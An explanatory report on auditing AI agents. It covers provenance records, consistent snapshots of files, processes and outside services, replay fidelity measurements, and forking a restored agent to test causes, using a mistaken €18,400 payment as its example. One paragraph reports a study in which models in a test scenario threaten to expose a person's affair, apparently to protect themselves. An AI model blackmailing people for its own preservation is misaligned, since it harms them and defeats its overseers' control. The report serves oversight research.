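- delegating to another agent

Each record identifies the inputs and outputs, with hashes of the content and labels for its source and trustworthiness. It also contains a hash of the previous record, so later tampering can be detected.

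For the 9 March merge, the record would list the February note as a source and identify the entries that the summary replaced. A compaction record lists which of the user's constraints survived and points to the full transcript. A rollback record links the restored memory to the matching versions of the files, the transcript and the model server's cache, since restoring one without the others can leave the agent in a state it was never in. The operator must keep any part of a transcript that contributed to a memory for as long as it keeps the memory, or the links will point to deleted text.

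The researchers tested the records on 240 multi-step runs, half of them with a planted fault, such as a dropped constraint or an incomplete rollback. The full records revealed 98.3% of the faults, with no false alarms, and identified the step that caused the fault in the same share of faulty runs. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults. When the researchers removed the links between pieces of content, the records identified the right step in 48.3% of the faulty runs.

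The test favours the proposal, because the researchers planted the kinds of fault they had designed the records to catch. They have not yet tried it on live agents in production. The basic records are small and add little delay, averaging 524 bytes with a median delay of at most 82 microseconds per transfer. But those figures exclude the full texts that the records point to and the model calls needed to detect when a summary has dropped a constraint by rewording it. Commercial providers may also hide the state of their cache, in which case the harness can only record that state as unknown.

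Detailed records and old copies also preserve information that someone may later ask the operator to erase. When a user asks LEDGER to forget a fact, it removes the fact from current and past answers, but Islam and colleagues note that the fact remains in earlier snapshots and run logs. The operator has to clear those separately, and can then no longer restore that part of the memory.

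## Can files, processes, memory and outside services be frozen together and copied?

Restoring the memory store of 2 March gives the auditor the purchasing agent's notes, but not the files the agent was working on, the programs it had running or the records it had changed on other companies' servers. Forking the agent from just before the payment requires a snapshot of all of these, and the copies must be consistent with each other. This is hard to achieve if the agent keeps working during the copying.

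### How a backup can describe a state that never existed

Suppose the agent marks each payment in an accounts database, which another company hosts, and then adds a line to a daily report on its own machine. A backup program copies both, a few minutes apart:

| Time | Agent | Backup program |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | | Copies the database, which lists the invoice as unpaid |
| 10:01 | Asks the database to mark the invoice as paid | |
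| 10:02 | Receives the database's confirmation | |
| 10:03 | Writes "paid €18,400" in the report | |
| 10:04 | | Copies the agent's files and memory |

Restoring this backup produces a report of a payment that is missing from the database. The report and this version of the database never existed together, because the agent wrote the report only after the database had changed. Reversing the order doesn't help. If the program copied the agent at 10:00 and the database at 10:04, the restored agent would be about to record a payment that the database already lists. Either way, a re-run would test how the agent handles a contradiction it never faced in March.

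In the lecture slides *Global States*, Blanton (2021) writes that a copy of a system's state must be "logically instantaneous". A single computer can usually achieve this by pausing its programs, but several computers have no exact shared clock, and messages may be travelling between them when copying starts.

### Consistent cuts

A cut divides each computer's history into events before and after its copy was made. The cut is consistent if every event before it also has its causes before it, so no copy may include the receipt of a message that the sender's copy shows as unsent. A message may have been sent but not yet received, as long as the snapshot includes the message. The backup above fails because the agent's copy contains a confirmation that the database's copy shows as unsent.

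In 1985, Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, published an algorithm that makes a consistent copy without stopping the work. They compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, where several photographers have to combine their pictures and cannot ask the birds to keep still. Applied to the agent and the database, the algorithm works like this:

1. The agent's computer saves its own state, then sends the database a special message, called a marker, before sending anything else.
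2. When the marker arrives, the database saves its state and sends a marker back, also before sending anything else.
3. The agent's computer saves any messages that arrive between its own copy and the returning marker, because these were in transit.

The algorithm assumes that messages arrive in the order they were sent, so the marker separates the messages that belong to the snapshot from those that don't.

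The combined state may not have existed at any single moment, but Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through it between its state when the copying started and its state when the copying finished. The proof swaps neighbouring events that happened on different computers and had no effect on each other. Such a snapshot is good enough for restarting after a crash, and it would give an auditor a realistic starting point for forks. It is weaker support for an event finding that depends on exactly what the database contained when the agent paid.

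Every participant has to follow the marker rules, and a bank is unlikely to do so for a customer's agent. Systems built for agents usually take the simpler approach of copying the state between two tool calls, when the agent is idle.

### What ordinary checkpoints capture

Many agent products offer checkpoints, but the word covers several kinds of copy:

| Kind of copy | What it captures | What it omits |
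|---|---|---|
| Framework checkpoint | The agent program's own variables, such as the conversation | Files, running processes, separate long-term memory, outside services |
| File archive | Working files, often with the transcript | Running processes, outside services |
| Container checkpoint | Processes with their memory, and changed files if the tool adds them | State held in hardware, some connections, outside services |
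| Virtual-machine image | The memory of a whole virtual computer, and its disk if the operator copies both | Outside services; network connections may break |

LangGraph is a framework from the company LangChain for building an agent as a graph of steps. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves the graph's state after each step, but an operator can choose to save only when the run ends, in which case there is no saved state from just before the payment. Long-term memory belongs in separate "stores", which LangChain describes as outside the graph state, so a checkpoint of the March run might not contain the February note. LangChain's "replay" re-runs every step after the checkpoint, including model calls and requests to outside services.

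File archives are simple and small. *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) tested them with OpenAI's Codex coding agent and GPT-5.4 on 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Each archive held the working files, the transcript and the facts the agent had discovered, but not the version-control history, installed Python packages, running processes or tool sessions. Archives took an average of 4.38 seconds to create and 9.69 seconds to restore. Their average compressed size was 13.9 megabytes, so a purchasing agent that made one of that size before each of 200 daily payments would need about 2.8 gigabytes of storage a day.

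Akewar and Ranjan also measured how much time the archives saved after a simulated crash. The first saved 100 seconds compared with starting again. The second, taken one step later, saved no measurable time (estimate −1.1 seconds, 95% interval −9.5 to 8.4). The runs had only three or four steps, and the first step contained about three quarters of the work, so longer tasks could give a different result. But for an auditor, the most useful checkpoint is the last one before the payment, even if the agent could redo the preceding step in seconds.

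A container is a group of processes that the operating system isolates and gives its own view of the files. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a Linux tool that saves such processes, with their memory and open files, and rebuilds them later. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* lists the tool's limits. CRIU cannot save most programs that use a hardware device directly, because it cannot determine what state the program has loaded into the device. It also cannot save a program running under a debugger, so it cannot be used on an agent while rr is recording. Programs with a window on an ordinary Linux desktop are a problem too, because part of their state is in the separate program that draws the screen. Connections to anything outside the container need special options.

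The files need to be copied separately. The CRIU manual warns that a program left running after a checkpoint can delete files or alter connections, causing a later restore to fail, and it advises taking a file-system snapshot too. Podman, a program for running containers, includes changed files in the archives it exports. It also includes attached storage volumes, where an agent might keep its notes, unless the operator excludes them.

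Investigators already use container checkpoints. Documentation from Kubernetes (2022), a system for running containers on many machines, describes copying a suspicious container without the container detecting it, then restoring the copy in a sandbox as often as needed. The feature was experimental at first, but the interface for requesting a checkpoint has been on by default since Kubernetes 1.30, according to CRIU. An auditor could examine an agent the same way without interrupting its work.

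Virtual-machine images include the operating system as well. AWS uses Firecracker, a program that runs small virtual machines, to save the memory, disk and network connections of applications on one of its services. But the Firecracker documentation does not guarantee that network connections will work after a restore. An operator who uses Firecracker directly also has to copy the disk separately, at the same point as the memory, or the memory may refer to files that have since changed.

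### How Planarian takes a snapshot

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, present a system that covers outside services as well as the agent's own machine. The agent's local tools run in a Podman container. Its calls to outside services go through a proxy, which logs them in order. To take a snapshot, Planarian does the following:

1. It waits for any commands and outside calls in progress to finish, and holds back new ones.
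2. It freezes all the processes in the container.
3. It uses CRIU to save the memory that has changed since the previous snapshot.
4. It uses the file system, ZFS, to take a snapshot of the files.
5. It notes the current position in the log of outside calls, for example "after call 41".
6. If every part succeeded, it marks the snapshot as committed. Otherwise the snapshot remains pending, and Planarian does not treat it as valid.
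7. It unfreezes the processes and lets new calls through.

Waiting for calls to finish means no message is in transit, so the snapshot cannot contain a reply without its request. Freezing the processes keeps the files and memory consistent with each other while Planarian copies them. The file snapshot is fast because ZFS uses copy-on-write, which writes each change to a new place on the disk instead of overwriting data that a snapshot still refers to. Taking a snapshot therefore only requires recording where the current data is.

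Planarian does not rewind the model's context. After a rollback, the harness keeps the old conversation and adds a description of the restored state, so that the agent can learn from its failed attempts. This makes sense for an agent that is still trying to finish a task, but the March agent's context contained nothing about what happened after the payment. An auditor would therefore also have to restore the context from the trace.

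### What the snapshots cost

To measure the overhead, Guo and colleagues recorded the tool calls of agents using GPT-5.6-luna, then replayed them with and without snapshots on a 24-core server. With a snapshot after every tool call, nine system-administration tasks took 1% longer and 16 software-building tasks took less than 3% longer. Copying everything each time made them take 20% and 59% longer, respectively. On 50 tasks that changed a database through the proxy, Planarian added 3% to the running time, including the time to roll back both the container and the database.

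In a separate test with 8 gigabytes of data, Planarian took its second snapshot 74 times as fast as a full copy for memory and 231 times as fast for files. Its low overhead on the agent tasks also depends on the model being slow, because Planarian can take a snapshot while the agent waits for the model's answer. A faster model would leave less time for this work.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) designed DeltaBox, a sandbox for agents that try many solutions and often go back to an earlier state. They found that a typical step in such a search changed about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts a new writable layer on top. It also keeps a frozen duplicate of the process, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes it.

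Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox by replaying searches for solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems in a virtual machine with 8 gigabytes of memory. A checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds, all while the agent was waiting for the model, and a rollback took 1.86 milliseconds on average. On the same workload, E2B, a sandbox that copies whole virtual machines, took 1,072 milliseconds to checkpoint and 425 to restore.

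These speeds matter less to an auditor who arrives three weeks later, because the frozen duplicates exist only in the memory of a running machine. DeltaBox also saves CRIU copies, and it restored a process from one in 9.29 milliseconds. But it normally keeps recent copies in a memory cache, so reading them from an archive would take longer. DeltaBox can also delete checkpoints that the search no longer requires. The manufacturer would have to export the checkpoint from before the payment and protect it from deletion.

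### Undoing changes on someone else's server

Because a position in a call log does not contain a copy of the database, Planarian uses compensating actions, which are operations that undo earlier ones, to return the database to an earlier state. If the agent replaces the supplier's account number in the accounts database, the proxy expands this request into three operations, which save the old rows, make the change, and record which rows it affected. The database carries out all three or none. To return from call 44 to the position after call 41, Planarian undoes calls 44, 43 and 42 in that order. It restores the rows that the agent changed or deleted and removes the rows that the agent added.

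The prototype does this only for SQL databases. The proxy blocks any request it cannot make reversible, so the request never reaches the service. An agent working under that rule could not have sent the €18,400 unless the operator had exempted the bank or written a way to reverse payments.

Compensation also changes the live service. If the auditor used it to return the accounts database to 2 March, every employee would see the old account number, and the agent's entries from the next three weeks would disappear. Compensation is useful for discarding an agent's work, but an auditor who only wants to look at the earlier state needs a separate copy.

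The same problem prevents forking. Planarian can turn one local snapshot into several sandboxes, each with its own files and memory, but the database behind the proxy has only one current state. If one fork marks the invoice as paid and another refuses to pay it, the database cannot hold both results. Undoing the first fork's change to prepare for the second would also undo it for the first. Planarian therefore blocks a forked sandbox from using a service that offers only compensation.

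Some databases can be forked. Guo and colleagues name Neon, which makes copy-on-write branches of a PostgreSQL database, and Dolt, which lets users branch and merge data much as programmers branch and merge code. If the manufacturer kept its accounts in one of these, each fork could have its own branch.

### Forks that are too alike

A fork starts as an exact duplicate, which can cause problems. In a post on virtual-machine snapshots, Brooker (2022) explains that clones start with the same memory contents and even the same processor registers, but many distributed systems rely on each machine generating unique values. Two forks of the purchasing agent might give different payments the same identifier, and a payment service could ignore the second as a repeat. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) adds that saved memory can contain cryptographic secrets, so the operator has to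 protect a snapshot as carefully as a password file.

Copying the state of the random-number generator could also distort an audit's statistics. If the model runs inside the snapshot, every fork may start from the same state. Fifty forks could then all produce the same answer, and the auditor might mistake this for a very consistent agent. Each fork therefore needs a new seed, unless the auditor is trying to reproduce the original run exactly.

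### What no snapshot can bring back

Planarian's consistency guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent reads or writes, but other people often change a company's accounts. If a colleague corrects the supplier's phone number after the agent has edited the same row, restoring the old row could erase the correction. The colleague's work may also have influenced the agent, and the agent's call log would not show who made the change.

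Emails and payments leave the operator's control once they are sent. The agent can send a correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message. The bank can try to recover the €18,400, but a fraudster may have emptied the account by then. Even if the bank succeeds, the statement will show both the payment and the refund. Dong and colleagues mention deferring such outputs until the work is final. A harness could hold the agent's emails for an hour, which would give people time to cancel them but make the agent slower to deal with.

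Credentials can expire between the snapshot and the restore. The process memory from 2 March may contain a login token that the accounts service no longer accepts. The restored agent would then get an error that the original did not get. New credentials would fix the error but give the restored agent access to live accounts. A token that still works is more dangerous, because the restored agent could make a real payment. The auditor should therefore block the network before running the restored agent, as with replays.

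Finally, many services keep no history that a customer can query. If a fork looks up the supplier's old account in the payment service, a query the March agent never made, the result can only come from the service's current data.

### Test copies of services

The auditor can replace an outside service with an imitation and control its state. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) uses this approach to test customer-service agents for a simulated airline, shop and telephone company, with a second model playing the customer. Before each of the customer's turns, the software saves the conversation, the agent's state, the simulated customer's state, the company's database and the random seed. It can then load this snapshot, have the customer reply differently and continue. Everything the agent can change is inside one program, so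 all of it can be copied.

The manufacturer could build something similar for the March payment by loading an export of its accounts from 2 March into a separate database, serving the saved copy of the supplier's page, and connecting the payment tool to an imitation bank. The database would be close to the original because it would contain the original data. The bank and the payment service are harder to imitate because the manufacturer knows them only from their documentation and past replies. A simple imitation might accept every payment, even though the real bank might delay the first payment to a new account and ask for confirmation.

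An auditor can check an imitation by sending it the requests recorded in March and comparing its replies with the recorded ones. This reveals obvious mistakes, but it does not show how the real service would have answered requests it never received. For those, the auditor can run the forks with each plausible reply, such as "account confirmed", "account unknown" and a timeout. If the agent pays whichever reply it gets, the missing reply hardly matters to the finding. If it pays only after "account confirmed", the audit report should state that the result depends on an assumption about the payment service.

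## How can one tell whether a replay is faithful?

An auditor who has restored the purchasing agent's files, notes and database still has to check that the restored agent matches the agent as it was on 2 March. Replay fidelity is the measured agreement between a reproduction and the original on stated points of comparison. The auditor has to state the points because a reproduction can match on one and differ on another.

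### What to compare

| Point of comparison | For the purchasing agent | What a match can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output | The text that the tools returned | Changes to data that no tool printed |
| Database contents | The rows in the accounts database | Anything the programs keep only in memory |
| Task verdict | Whether the agent paid the invoice | How it reached the payment |
| Hidden process state | Login sessions, cached data, the state of the random-number generator | Any state the auditor didn't think to compare |
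| Later behaviour | What the restored agent does next, given the same inputs | What it would do with other inputs |

People who build debuggers had this problem long before agents existed. In *Debug Determinism* (2011), Zamfir, Altekar and colleagues criticised replay tools, including some of their own, that recorded less to run faster. Some of these tools guaranteed only that the replay would produce the same output. If a faulty program added 2 and 2 and printed 5, the replay might add 1 and 4, which gives the same output without the fault. Other tools guaranteed the same failure but not the same cause. A server that lost messages because of a programming error might lose them in the replay because of network congestion, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the program needs no repair.

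Zamfir and colleagues propose a score for how faithfully a tool replays a failure. A tool gets 1 if it reproduces the failure with its original cause, 1/n if it reproduces the failure with a different cause, and 0 if it doesn't reproduce the failure, where n is the number of possible causes. Suppose the purchasing agent could have paid the wrong account because the payment service confirmed it, because the check timed out, or because the agent skipped the check. A replay that reproduced the payment with the wrong cause would score 1/3. The score is hard to calculate because an auditor rarely knows all the possible causes.

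Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, lists seven things that people may mean when they say an agent's run replays, ranging from identical bytes in the log to an identical outside world. He checked all 317,296 possible stopping points in 5,540 public logs and could rebuild the recorded state at every one. But 36,251 of the points (11%) fell between a request to a model and its answer, where it was unsafe to continue the run because the model might or might not have answered. A log can therefore be enough to inspect an agent's state but not to continue its run. Nakajima was testing claims about his own software, ActiveGraph, and qualified them after these results.

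The recorder also limits what an auditor can compare, because a recording made at one level of detail leaves events at lower levels unknown (*Execution replay and debugging*).

### Replaying 71 failed runs

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) measured how much the choice of comparison matters. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as a phone, email and a music service, where agents complete tasks by writing code that calls the apps. They took the 71 failed runs from an archive of GPT-4o runs and executed the recorded code of each again in a fresh copy of AppWorld, without using a model.

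They tried two ways of handling random numbers. Under the declared settings, they used the seed 123 and did not interfere with the random-number generator after that. In the other version, they also reset the generator to 123 before every step. They replayed each run twice each way, and counted a match only if both attempts agreed with the archive:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
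|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

AppWorld's grading program produced the verdict, which included the number of tests passed. One run did not finish within the time limit, so its final database and verdict are unknown in both versions.

The two versions differed by 26 runs under the strict check but by only 4 when the printed output did not have to match. Under the declared settings, 29 runs failed the strict check. In 25 of them, the first difference was in text that depended on the expiry time of a login token, a string that proves a user has logged in. AppWorld sets this time partly at random. Liu and Lu let these 25 runs continue, and 24 ended with the same database changes and verdict as the original. In the other 4 of the 29 runs, the printed output and verdict matched,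 but the database differed in the phone app's data, including its stored codes for resetting passwords.

Differences in the text still matter to an auditor. The recorded code kept running despite a changed token, but a live model would read the new text and might respond to it.

The strict check also rejected some kinds of run much more often than others. Under the declared settings, all 41 runs with at most one login passed, but only 1 of the 30 runs with more than one did. None of the 20 runs that used several apps passed, so an auditor who kept only exact replays would have lost all of them. When the generator was reset, 18 of the 20 passed. Liu and Lu did not test whether excluding these runs would change a study's conclusions.

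Some researchers exclude failed replays. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, retried a replay up to three times when it diverged from the saved run, and excluded the cases where replay failed. *SecondChance* (2026), which tests how agents recover from errors, treats outcomes as unverified if they depend on a part of the replay that diverged. An audit report should at least count the failures and describe the runs in which they occurred.

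The result can also depend on when the databases are compared. Liu and Lu compared them before the grading program ran. If they had exported them afterwards in the simplest way, only 35 and 58 runs would have passed the strict check, instead of 42 and 68. The grading program had switched the export code to a different copy of the database, so the export no longer showed what the agent had left behind. In all ten affected runs of the version with resets, exporting from the original database restored the match.

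These counts come from one old version of AppWorld and one model's runs, and many of the tasks were closely related. Liu and Lu also chose 12 runs from another benchmark to cover different tools, and found no differences when they replayed them. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to how often replays fail in general.

### When matching states behave differently

One of the 71 runs had 65 steps, 20 logins and 1,365 requests to the apps. It passed the strict check in both versions, and the full database contents also matched. However, the random-number generators were in different states, which none of the checks covered.

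Liu and Lu added one line of code to both versions to make the music service send a password-reset code to the same email address. Both versions reported success in the same words but stored different codes, because the service generates each code at random. When Liu and Lu gave both random number generators the same seed just before the request, the stored data matched. Either code would have worked, so the difference matters only to an auditor who needs an exact reproduction.

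The login tokens had a larger effect. Resetting the generator before each step gave all 20 logins the same token, as in the archived run, while the declared settings gave 20 different tokens. The output check could not detect this difference because the agent's code had printed only the first token.

Liu and Lu then added code that logged out with the latest token and tried to read data and add a playlist with the first. With 20 different tokens, logging out cancelled only the latest, so the service accepted both requests, but with a single shared token, it refused both because logging out had cancelled that token. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing databases would not have revealed the problem.

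To confirm the cause, Liu and Lu made both versions log out with the first token, and both then rejected the requests. When both logged out with a different token, both accepted the requests, although only one of two planned repetitions finished. This evidence comes from a single run and from code written to expose the difference. Auditors still have reason to test what a restored agent can do next, especially if the forks will log in, log out or generate codes.

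Some test environments leave less room for hidden state. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a simulated back office that stores its whole state in one data structure and has only deterministic tools. The software repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches byte for byte before anyone can change a step. The same check would be less reliable for a company's accounting software, which may keep sessions and caches that don't appear in any tool result.

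### Copies that agree with one another

Testing a snapshot by restoring it several times and comparing the copies can give a perfect result even when every copy is wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) reported this finding in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp used the environment from *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent fills gaps in a plan, such as a course timetable, by looking up items and checking them against rules. They wrote their own snapshot software for it and replaced the model with a fixed program that had the right answers and retried failed calls.

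With no random failures, the snapshots looked excellent. Five restored copies had the same hash in all 144 tests, and the hash changed in all 45 cases where the researchers deliberately altered one field. They then made tool calls fail at random, at a rate of 5% or 20%, and compared what happened after the restore with how the live run had continued:

| How the state was reproduced | States that differed from the live run, 5% failures | 20% failures |
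|---|---|---|
| New run from the start with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored into a program with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot that also saved the random stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Five copies restored with the same seed agreed with one another in all 24 states, at both failure rates. They could still all be wrong, because each copy restarts the seed's series of outcomes from the beginning instead of continuing from the snapshot. For example, a seed might produce this series for tool calls: works, works, fails, works, works, fails, works. If the snapshot is taken after four calls, the live run's next three calls work, fail and work, but each copy's next three work, work and fail.

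The auditor couldn't detect this error from the snapshot's hash because the snapshot did not include the position in the random number series. The restored copies differed from the live run in 38% and 83% of states, about as often as runs with unrelated random numbers would have (an estimated 45% and 84%). To catch the error, the auditor needs a reference that does not come from the snapshot, such as the live run's continuation or a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps.

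The final grade was the same in every comparison because the program kept retrying until its calls worked. An auditor who compared only final grades would have found no fault with any snapshot. A model might react differently to a failed call, for example by giving up or trying another tool, but the experiment did not test this.

A restore can also fail without warning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, the program kept using the databases already in memory and reported no error. They noticed only because they compared a hash of the restored data with the original's hash. After they cleared the old databases from memory, all 25 restored copies matched.

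### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a replay certificate with any experiment that restores an agent and continues its run. The certificate reports the measured rate at which restored states agree with a separate reference when both follow the same fixed series of actions. Researchers set the required rate in advance and count restores that failed or never finished.

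A certificate for exact agreement requires the restored run to match the reference step by step when both use the same random numbers. An auditor needs this to claim that a particular run would have gone differently if a single input had changed. To report a tendency, such as how often the March agent pays, an auditor needs only a certificate for distributional agreement, which requires the two sets of runs to show the same behaviors at about the same rates.

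A snapshot can fail the exact test and still be suitable for estimating rates. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp used no seed, restored runs differed from live runs in 11 of 24 states at one failure rate and 19 of 24 at the other. But two live runs also differed from each other in 13 and 18 of the 24 states, so the restored runs varied about as much as live runs. This is encouraging but does not establish that the rates are equal.

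Showing that two rates are nearly equal takes many runs. If each set has n independent runs and the true rate is p in both, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1−p)/n)

With 50 runs in each set and a rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is 10 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 20 points either way. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore not rule out a large difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that their planned experiment would need about 1,500 pairs of runs to show that two rates are within 5 points of each other.

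A replay may be unable to reproduce a hosted model's answers exactly. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent requests with the same seed, none of four answers from a hosted model matched the originals, while all 34 from a server they controlled did. The auditor can still certify the rest of the system by using the recorded model answers in place of new ones.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined several earlier methods for continuing an agent's run from an intermediate point and found no measured certificate reported for any of them. One of these methods is in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compared how an agent continues from 590 points in AppWorld runs when given its context from just before compaction and when given the new summary. The software reached each point by executing the recorded code again, and it checked a hash of the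 task and the code. This check confirms that both versions followed the same instructions, but not that they reached the same state. Nobody has measured whether the 590 pairs of states matched, though they may well have, since AppWorld gave identical results in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own short tests.

Certificates have limits too. A perfect score on 24 states, even if they were a random sample, would be compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to about 14%. A certificate also covers only the actions in the test. If the test never logs out, for example, it won't reveal a problem with cancelled tokens.

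### A report for the purchasing agent

Liu and Lu recommend reporting several levels of agreement instead of calling a run simply "replayable". They also keep "different" separate from "unknown", since a comparison that nobody completed is not evidence of a mismatch. For the March payment, a report with invented results might look like this:

| Object compared | Moment | Reference | Tolerance | Result | Still unknown |
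|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent by the harness | Every step up to the payment | Trace of 2 March | Exact, except for random request identifiers | Match | Activity inside the tools |
| Memory store, including search counters | Just before the invoice arrived | Hash saved on 2 March | Exact | Match | Results of searches the agent never made |
| Accounts database | Just before the payment request, with no grading program running | Rows the agent read, as saved in the trace | Exact, ignoring row order | Match | Rows the agent did not read |
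| Random stream and login sessions | From the snapshot to the end of the run | The rest of the March trace, using the recorded model answers | Same local tool results in the same order | Different: a login had expired | Effects on forks that take other steps |
| Imitation payment service | During the account check | Reply recorded on 2 March | Exact | Match | Replies to new requests |
| How often the agent pays | From the restored state to the end of the run | None | Within 5 percentage points | Unknown | Whether restoring the agent changed the rate |

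The report supports an event finding about how the harness handled the recorded inputs. It also shows that the auditor needs to replace the expired login with one that works only in the sandbox and repeat the comparison before starting any forks.

The last row is unknown because the original agent handled the invoice only once. The auditor can estimate how often the restored agent pays it, but has no March rate to compare that with. In March, the manufacturer could have run the live agent repeatedly on test invoices, with an imitation bank, and compared its payment rate with that of restored copies on the same invoices. If it does this regularly for a few typical tasks, a later auditor will at least know how closely restored copies usually match the live agent.

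## What can be learned by changing one thing and running the agent again?

Once an auditor can restore the March agent and knows how closely the copy matches the original, they can use the copy to test explanations of the payment. The trace shows that the agent read the February note and then paid the invoice. To find out whether the note made the payment more likely, the auditor can run many forks with the note and many without it, and compare how often each group pays the invoice.

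### Why reading the trace is not enough

People usually explain an agent's failure by reading the transcript, or having a model read it, and naming the step that went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that this method cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened in the same run. They cite an analysis of 150 agent runs that listed poor checking of results among the ways agents fail, but found that poor checking was also common in successful runs. Likewise, the purchasing agent may have read unconfirmed notes before making many correct payments.

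A model's stated reasons can mislead too. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a test scenario in which models sometimes threaten to expose a person's affair, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of written reasoning that ended in blackmail, cut them off before each sentence in turn, and had the model continue 100 times. Someone reading the original reasoning would probably have blamed self-preservation, but the outcome hardly changed when sentences about the model's own survival were removed and did not reappear in the continuation. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

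*DoVer* (2025) treats an explanation drawn from a log as a hypothesis and tests it by changing a plan or message at a saved step and letting the agents continue. It also reports that adding checkpoints to existing agent software took considerable engineering, which may be why many analysts still rely on reading logs.

### The design, with invented numbers

For the February note, the test has five steps:

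1. Restore the agent as it was just before it searched its memory on 2 March.
2. Write down the one thing to change and the outcome to count, before seeing any results.
3. Run many forks with the change.
4. Run as many control forks, in which the auditor deliberately changes nothing, from the same state and with the same software.
5. Compare the outcome rates.

The effect of the note is the payment rate with the note minus the payment rate without it. Suppose 100 forks gave these results:

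| Forks | Paid | Did not pay | Payment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control forks, with the note | 31 | 19 | 62% |
| Forks without the note | 14 | 36 | 28% |

The effect is 62 − 28 = 34 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38/50 + 0.28 × 0.72/50) = 0.094

or 9.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 16 to 52 points. The note probably made the payment more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

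The agent did not pay in 38% of the control forks, although nobody had changed anything in them. Without these forks, the auditor might compare the altered forks with the original run, in which the agent paid, and wrongly conclude that removing the note prevented 72% of payments.

The two rates also bear on the single payment of 2 March. If the rates were exact, 62 of every 100 runs would pay with the note and 28 would pay without it. At most 28 of those 62 would therefore have paid without the note, so at least 34 of them, or 55%, depended on it. If the March run was typical, there is at least a 55% chance that the payment would not have happened without the note. The true bound could be lower, because both rates are estimates. Re-runs usually can't bring an auditor any closer than this to the "why" in an event finding.

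Detecting small effects takes many more forks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp plan their sample sizes with the usual rule that an effect must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of detection. With 50 forks in each group and rates near 50%, the smallest effect that meets this rule is 28 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 10 points would take about 390 forks in each group.

Canale and Soulis's benchmark asks a model to repair another agent's failed run by replacing one action. From the restored state, the agent continues five times with the replacement and five times with its original action, as control forks. The score is the difference in success rates. When they restarted failed runs at a random step and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the controls, the repairing model would have received credit for these recoveries.

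In one failed run, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. Most of the 13 models tested rewrote the email at step 43. After most of these rewrites, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five controls. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five controls. The control success rate can therefore differ between neighbouring steps, although with five runs some of that difference may be chance. Over 62 failed runs, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points.

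A repair can work without removing the original cause. Requiring a phone call to the supplier would probably have stopped the March payment whether the agent had relied on the note, the web page or the payment service. The call is therefore a good safeguard, but its success would not show which of the three had misled the agent.

Wang and colleagues warn that a fork with one declared change does not prove a cause by itself, and that a study must also state its controls, repetitions and other possible explanations. Searching through many changes is especially risky. If an auditor uses 95% intervals to test 20 notes that have no effect, on average one will appear to matter by chance.

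### Changing only one thing

Deleting a note can change more than the auditor intended. If the memory search returns the five best notes, the sixth-best will take the deleted note's place. The agent may also still find the deleted information in an old summary. Macar and colleagues had this problem when they removed ideas from models' reasoning, because the models often wrote the same idea again a few sentences later. They regenerated the text until the idea no longer appeared, and counted the attempts. An auditor should similarly search the altered forks for the content of the February note, not just the note itself.

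The closest published experiment to removing a note is by Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*. Their agent, a small Qwen model, answered questions by searching Wikipedia. For each document the agent read, they deleted it from the search results, left the others in place, and re-ran the rest of the search. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent had read a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but did not mention her party. Without that passage, the agent never learned whose party to look up.

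Across 23,322 such deletions, 35.7% of the documents seemed to help the agent even though they did not help a model answer the question directly. An auditor who looks only for documents that discuss payments could therefore miss one that sent the agent to the wrong web page. The percentage is less certain because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared each altered run with one original run and relied on temperature zero to limit random variation. Some documents may have appeared useful only because the run changed by chance, and control forks would have shown how many.

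Pakhomov and Nijkamp sort edits to an agent's history into four kinds, each of which tests a different explanation:

| Kind of edit | Example for the purchasing agent | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history: correct an error in the record | The note reads "supplier has not changed banks" | Whether the error influenced the agent |
| Provenance swap: keep the words but change their source | The same note appears as a message from a colleague | Whether the agent trusted the note because of where it came from |
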